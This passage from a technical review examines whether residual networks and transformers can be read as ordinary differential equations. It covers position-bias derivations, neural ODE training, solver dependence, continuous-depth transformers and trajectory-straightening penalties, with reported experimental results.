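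They did not test any of these predictions on a trained model. Their simulations use a small linear network with fixed matrices, 48 positions and 12 layers, and a loss that depends mostly on the last token. Average influence was 3.23 in the first fifth of the positions, 0.14 in the middle three fifths and 1.35 in the last fifth, where 1 would be an even share. They also propose a training penalty to even out influence. It worked almost perfectly in the simulation, but each simulated position had its own adjustable gain, which real transformers lack.

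The derivation does not need the ODE limit either. For a network with N layers, Huan and Yuan give the exact formula

P₀ = (I + B₀)(I + B₁) ⋯ (I + B_{N−1}) P_N,

where Bₙ is the transposed Jacobian of layer n's correction. Multiplying out the brackets gives P_N, which again passes straight back, plus terms in which the gradient goes through at least one layer's correction. This is ordinary backpropagation, which works in any layered network.

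### The same curve from separate layers

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shaped curve of influence by token position for untrained transformers while keeping the layers separate. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so each token spreads its attention roughly evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. If each layer outputs a mixture with weight α on the average of these tokens' states and 1 − α on the token's own state, two layers and three tokens are enough to produce a U. The table shows each token's share of the influence on the last token's final state.

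| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (α = 1) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Equal mixture (α = ½) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The first token gains influence because the average at every position includes it, and these averages build up from layer to layer. The last token gains influence from the skip connections. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens, Chowdhury's formula ranked the positions by influence almost exactly as measurements did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference.

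The size of the corrections matters here. The share that passes straight through H layers is (1 − α)ᴴ. With 24 layers, this is 8% for α = 0.1 but less than 0.00001% for α = 0.5. If α shrinks like c/H, as it would in an ODE limit, the share approaches e⁻ᶜ instead of zero as H grows. The last token's advantage in very deep networks therefore depends on small corrections, but not on neighbouring layers being similar.

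The U was still there in the same Qwen2 model after pretraining, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that training does not overcome the architecture's bias. But the training tasks could also produce a U. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that models favoured the start when trained on tasks requiring long-term retrieval, favoured the end when trained on tasks that mostly required recent information, and showed the U when trained on both. Salvatore and colleagues agree that the architecture affects the result, so both explanations may be partly right.

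The best evidence from trained models comes from Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They also treat each layer as a mixture of a token's own state and attention to earlier tokens, but they measure the mixing weight separately for each layer. They compared the predicted influence of each position with measured gradients in 30 combinations of models and datasets, with models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured error as how far the predicted influence would have to move to match the measurements, as a fraction of the text's length. The error averaged 0.09, compared with 0.62 for predictions from attention alone and 0.60 for predictions from a fixed equal mixture.

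Herasimchyk and colleagues mention Euler's method as a reason to let the mixing weight vary, because a solver can take steps of different sizes. The ODE view was therefore a useful source of ideas, but the calculation multiplies one matrix per layer and does not take a limit in depth.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also made the attention outputs of six models stronger or weaker, and influence shifted towards earlier or later tokens as predicted in all 24 comparisons. This supports the view that the mixing between attention and skip connections is a cause of the influence curve. It does not yet explain wrong answers, because a token can strongly influence the output without helping the model retrieve the right fact. The researchers leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work. Repeating the intervention on questions whose answers lie in the middle of the prompt would test that link.

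## Networks built as differential equations

A neural ODE is a differential equation by definition, so we can study its vector field directly, without first checking whether its layers approximate an ODE, as we would for an ordinary residual network. If the ODE view makes networks interpretable, the benefit should be clearest here.

### Running and training a neural ODE

A solver runs a neural ODE by starting from the input x(0) and following the vector field v(x, t, θ) to a final time T. With an adaptive solver, the nearest equivalent to the number of layers is the number of times the solver evaluates v. This number isn't fixed. It depends on the input and on how quickly v changes along the path from that input.

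Training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ. Chen and colleagues obtain it from the backward equation of the control view, where a(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time t:

da/dt = −a · ∂v/∂x

d(loss)/dθ = ∫₀ᵀ a · ∂v/∂θ dt

The computer recalculates x(t) backwards at the same time instead of storing the path, so the memory it needs does not grow with the number of steps. But this recalculation can fail. Under dx/dt = −10x, differences between states shrink by a factor of about 22,000 in one unit of time, so running the equation backwards enlarges any rounding error by the same factor. The computer can instead store the solver's steps and backpropagate through them, as in an ordinary layered network.

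### The cost of trajectories that cannot cross

*On Neural Differential Equations* gives an example with three points on a line, where a linear readout has to separate −1 and ½ from 0. No flow on the line makes this possible, because 0 starts between the other two points and has to stay there. Separating a disc from the ring around it is the same problem in the plane.

The augmented neural ODEs of Dupont and colleagues solve it by adding coordinates that start at zero. For the three points, one extra coordinate a is enough, with the equations

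dx/dt = 0, da/dt = x².

At time 1, a equals 1 for the point −1, 0 for the point 0 and ¼ for the point ½, so a threshold at ⅛ separates the classes. In the plane, da/dt = ‖x‖² lifts the ring above the disc in the same way. The extra coordinate in this handmade field is easy to interpret because it is the squared distance from the centre. A trained model's extra coordinates may be much harder to interpret.

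A plain neural ODE can still fit a finite sample of points from the disc and the ring, because it can squeeze the disc's points through gaps between the ring's points. Dupont and colleagues found that the resulting flow is complicated, slow to solve and generalises poorly. When they left slices of the disc and ring out of the training data, the plain model's loss was much higher on those slices than on the training points, while the augmented model's loss was near zero on both.

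Augmentation also helped on images. The table shows test accuracy for models with equal numbers of parameters.

| Dataset | Plain neural ODE | Augmented neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| House numbers | 81.0% | 83.5% |

The plain model needed about 100 evaluations of the field to reach the same training loss on CIFAR-10 that the augmented model reached with about 50. Both were far less accurate than residual networks, which exceed 90% accuracy on this dataset.

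*Dissecting Neural ODEs* argues that a field that changes with time can separate nested rings without extra dimensions. This approach can work for a finite set of points but not for the whole disc and ring, because Dupont and colleagues' proof also covers such fields.

### Many vector fields for one classifier

We may not learn how a task has to be solved from even a simple and accurate field, because very different fields can give the same outputs. Suppose a model has to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and its equation runs for one unit of time. Under dx/dt = x, every nonzero state moves away from zero and ends at 2.718 times its starting value, while under dx/dt = −x it moves towards zero and ends at 0.368 times that value. If the second model's readout weight is e² (about 7.4) times the first's, both models give the same score for every input. But zero repels states in the first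 model and attracts them in the second, so an analysis of fixed points would give opposite accounts of the same classifier.

Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, tested whether training recovers a known field. They simulated a particle moving with friction over a landscape with three valleys. The model received the particle's starting position and velocity and had to predict which valley it would end up in. In the true field, each valley has a point that attracts nearby states. The trained field had no such points. It pushed the three classes into different regions, which was enough for the readout to separate them. The researchers conclude that classification data do not determine the field. The best solver-independent models were only about 79% accurate on this task, so some of the mismatch may come from imperfect learning.

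One way to reduce this freedom is to decide in advance where each class should end up. *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODE for classification purposes* (2026) gives each class its own resting point and trains the velocity field to carry inputs there. We then know what the end points mean, but the routes to them can still vary. This design also needs an extra dimension to separate a disc from a ring.

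### Vector fields that work with only one solver

A computer only approximates the exact flow of a neural ODE, and training may adapt the field to the solver's errors, so that it gives the right answers only with that solver. For example, the residual block that turns x into −x is one Euler step of size 1 along dx/dt = −2x. Two half-steps would each multiply the state by zero, so every input would end at zero. Four quarter-steps would give 0.0625x, which keeps the points in their original order, so a readout trained on the reversed order would get every class wrong.

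*ResNet After All?* (Ott, Katiyar and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the same paper, turns this into a test. If a model uses the flow of its field, a more accurate solver should give the same answers. The researchers trained a model on points from three nested rings, with the inner and outer rings in one class. With a step size of ½, the model was very accurate, but its trajectories crossed. When the researchers reduced the step size to ¼ without retraining, the readout could no longer separate the classes.

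Models became independent of the solver only when training used small enough steps. This happened between 65 and 129 evaluations of the field on the nested rings, and between 17 and 33 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy with the training solver did not clearly depend on step size, so it cannot be used to detect whether a model depends on its solver.

Checking that trajectories don't cross is also not enough. Ott and colleagues constructed a rotating system in which Euler steps of about 0.003 made two classes linearly separable, while steps of about 0.0003 did not. No trajectories crossed in either case. The larger steps made the rotation speeds slightly wrong, and these errors accumulated until a readout could tell the classes apart.

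They propose running the test during training. Every 50 training steps, their algorithm compares the model's accuracy on one batch with its accuracy under a more accurate solver. If the two differ by more than ten percentage points, it halves the solver's step size, and otherwise it lengthens it by 10%. On CIFAR-10, this gave 55.0% accuracy with an average of 21.9 evaluations, about as good as a search over fixed step sizes. However, ten points is a lenient threshold, and two solvers can give the same accuracy while following different paths, so to interpret trajectories we should compare them directly.

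### Learning a velocity or an average

In *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020), Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues found the same problem when the data came from a real ODE. They trained small networks to predict a swinging pendulum's next angle and velocity, placing each network inside one step of a solver. The network trained with Euler's method matched the data at the original time step but became less accurate when they halved the step. Networks trained with either of two Runge–Kutta methods, which are more accurate than Euler's, stayed accurate.

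We can see why with dx/dt = −x. Suppose the training data are states one unit of time apart, so that each is 0.368 times the previous one. A network inside one Euler step then learns the field −0.632x, because 1 − 0.632 = 0.368. This is the average velocity over the step, whereas the true field is the velocity at the start of the step, −x. A fourth-order Runge–Kutta method gives a field much closer to −x.

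| Solver used in training | Learned field | Result with one step | Result with two half-steps | Result with very small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | −0.632x | 0.368 | 0.468 | 0.531 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | −1.022x | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

Queiruga and colleagues conclude that the connection between residual networks and continuous systems is "superficial at best", but how close it is depends on the step size. If the states in this example were 0.1 time units apart, Euler training would give the field −0.952x. Following that field in very small steps would lead to 0.386 after one unit of time, much closer to the true 0.368. The connection is therefore closer for a residual network whose corrections are small and change gradually.

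They propose a design called ContinuousNet, in which the weights are functions of depth:

θ(t) = Σ (trained coefficient) × (fixed function of t)

We can then change the solver or the number of steps without changing these functions. With Euler's method and weights that stay constant within each step, the design is an ordinary residual network. Queiruga and colleagues report that they could shorten trained networks with little or no loss of accuracy. They also point out that if a single network represents the whole vector field, we cannot tell which weights belong to which stage of the computation. Functions that are nonzero only over part of the depth would restore the link between weights and stages.

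### Transformers with continuous depth

*Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model whose attention and MLP weights vary continuously with depth. A small network turns the depth t into a vector, and a linear map turns that vector into each weight matrix. The table compares the model with ordinary transformers of the same depth and width, trained on web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

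| Size | Ordinary transformer | Continuous-depth transformer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT small | 22.60 | 22.06 |
| GPT medium | 17.85 | 17.67 |
| GPT large | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| Llama 1B | 10.17 | 9.68 |

A language model can therefore have weights that vary smoothly with depth and still perform well. However, the models compared may not have the same number of trained parameters. If the vector has k entries, the linear map stores k numbers for every entry of a weight matrix, while a 24-layer transformer stores 24, one per layer.

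Using the same weights at every depth worked much worse. On a smaller collection of Wikipedia text, the small model had a perplexity of 36.27 with shared weights, and the continuous-depth model had 22.84. This matters for interpretation because sharing weights produces a field that does not change with time, which is the easiest kind to analyse for fixed points.

Tong and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the attention matrices grew with depth and peaked near the last layers. They then simulated 40 points moving under attention alone. The points clustered when the weights were constant but not when the weights grew as they did in the trained model. Growing weights could therefore let a model avoid the clustering that Geshkovski and colleagues proved for constant weights, but the simulation does not show how tokens behave in the trained model.

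They also take the larger eigenvalues as a sign of sharper attention, because they equate the variance of the attention scores with the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That formula holds for symmetric matrices but not in general. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, but its scores have a variance of 100 for independent standard normal vectors. The eigenvalues changed smoothly with depth, unlike those of ordinary transformers, but the design guarantees that smoothness.

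To explain individual predictions, Tong and colleagues calculated a Lyapunov exponent for each earlier token's effect on the next word. In a text about the band BIGBANG, the exponents highlighted the band's name when the next word was "its". The result is plausible, but the equation for each pair of tokens leaves out effects that pass through a third token. The result also needs an intervention test, such as replacing the highlighted word.

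Ordinary language models can also be converted into networks built from ODEs. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) treats each residual correction in two small Qwen3 models as a separate ODE and replaces its Euler step with a Runge–Kutta step. The converted models then train for another 100,000 steps to adapt their weights to the new solver. Good performance after that training would not show that the original layers already followed an ODE. The separate ODEs also do not have to form one smooth field.

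### Steering through the vector field

Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, replaced two layers of a six-layer transformer with an ODE that takes an extra input u:

dH/dt = α · F(H, t, u)

Here H is the set of token states and α is a learned scale. Jemley trained the ODE to complete "The movie was" with "good" when u = 1 and "bad" when u = −1. The model gave "good" a probability of 98.0% when u = 1 and "bad" a probability of 88.1% when u = −1. With u = 0, it gave "good" a probability of 91.4%.

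We know what u means because Jemley chose its meaning and trained the model to use it. This makes the model easier to control but does not explain the other variables in the field. The evidence is also limited to one sentence and a model with about 30 million parameters. Its loss of 6.449 was slightly below the ordinary transformer's 6.471, but both correspond to a perplexity above 600, so neither model had learned much about language.

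Jemley also compared trajectories between solvers, a stricter test than comparing accuracy. The trajectories from the four Euler steps used in training and from a more accurate adaptive solver differed by only 0.068%. The difference may be small partly because α had fallen to 0.065, which makes the state move less. Dividing the difference by the distance the state moved would be more informative.

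The adaptive solver needed 20 evaluations of the field for negative sentiment and 14 for positive. Jemley suggests that the field has to bend more to overcome the model's bias toward "good". But this solver, a Runge–Kutta method called Dormand–Prince, uses six new evaluations per step, so the difference is one extra step. We can use the number of steps to find where a path is harder to calculate, but not to learn what the model computes there.

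### Making trajectories straight

Another approach keeps separate layers but trains them to move the state in a common direction. Rout, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Depths*, add a penalty equal to

Σⱼ ‖Δⱼ − Δ̄‖²,

where Δⱼ is layer j's correction and Δ̄ is the average correction for that input. The penalty is zero only if the state moves in a straight line with equal steps. After training, they can remove the last layers and repeat the last remaining correction in their place. The table compares six-layer image classifiers with ordinary training, with LayerDrop (which skips random layers during training) and with the straightening penalty.

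| Dataset | Layers removed | Ordinary | LayerDrop | Straightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 99.06% | 98.96% | 98.90% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 78.61% | 90.56% | 98.05% |
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 47.22% | 67.49% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 42.26% | 43.46% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 37.89% | 41.01% | 40.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 11.92% | 18.36% | 23.27% |

On satellite images of clouds, the penalty lowered full-depth accuracy from 88.48% to 84.29%. Rout and colleagues tested only image and weather models, not language models.

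In their 12-layer transformers that forecast temperature, ordinary training without the penalty gave a cosine of about 0.15 to 0.55 between successive corrections, or angles of roughly 57° to 81°. With the penalty, the cosine was between 0.82 and 1, and the forecast error rose by at most about 11%. Ordinary training therefore produced sharp turns that the task did not require.

Straight paths are easy to describe, but they can make the path less informative. If every correction equals the first one, a network with N layers outputs

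x₀ + N · f₁(x₀),

so the first layer does all the work. Anyone who wants to explain the output then has to explain f₁, and the later states add nothing. Rout and colleagues approached this limit with an extremely strong penalty on a network that sharpens images of digits. One layer gave nearly the same output as all 12, but image quality was well below that of ordinary training.

### Models of measured quantities

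In the pendulum experiment, we can measure each variable in the ODE. The true equations are dρ/dt = v and dv/dt = −9.81 sin ρ, where ρ is the angle and v the angular velocity, so we can check whether the learned field has the right form. The data also include the states along the path. A classifier's training data include only the correct class for the end state, so fields with opposite stability can fit them equally well.

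Scientific neural ODEs do not always have this advantage. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (Samota, Chakraverty and Sethi, 2026) models poverty in 30 districts of the Indian state of Odisha. It uses six indicators, including the shares of households with electricity, piped water and a toilet, from surveys in 2007, 2015 and 2020. The ODE describes eight hidden variables, and a second network converts these into the six indicators.

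We can plot the predicted share of households with electricity and know what the curve means, but the hidden variables have no fixed meaning. If z is the hidden state and P is any invertible matrix, we can replace z with Pz and the field v(z) with P v(P⁻¹z). If we also adjust the networks before and after the ODE to match, every prediction stays the same. This holds for any neural ODE with a hidden state, including one that classifies images. Transforming the pendulum's angle and velocity this way would change what the variables stand for.

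The poverty model fits the surveys with a typical error of about 2.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence that its dynamics are right, because it has roughly 30,000 parameters for 540 survey values, and its starting state already depends on all three surveys. Samota and colleagues acknowledge that the period is short and that the model leaves out policies and economic shocks. Using the six indicators themselves as variables would make the equation easier to read, but many different fields would still fit three surveys per district.
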